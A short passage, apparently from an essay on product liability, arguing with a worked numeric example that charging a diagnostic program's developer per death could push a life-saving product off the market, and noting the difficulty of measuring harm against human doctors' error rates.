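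It could also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a diagnostic program saves 100 lives a year but causes five deaths. At $10 million per death, the developer would owe $50 million a year. If hospitals pay only $40 million a year for the program, the developer will withdraw it, and 95 more people will die each year. A court could charge only for harm beyond what human doctors would have caused, but it would need to know how often doctors make fatal mistakes, and hospitals may not have good records of that either.
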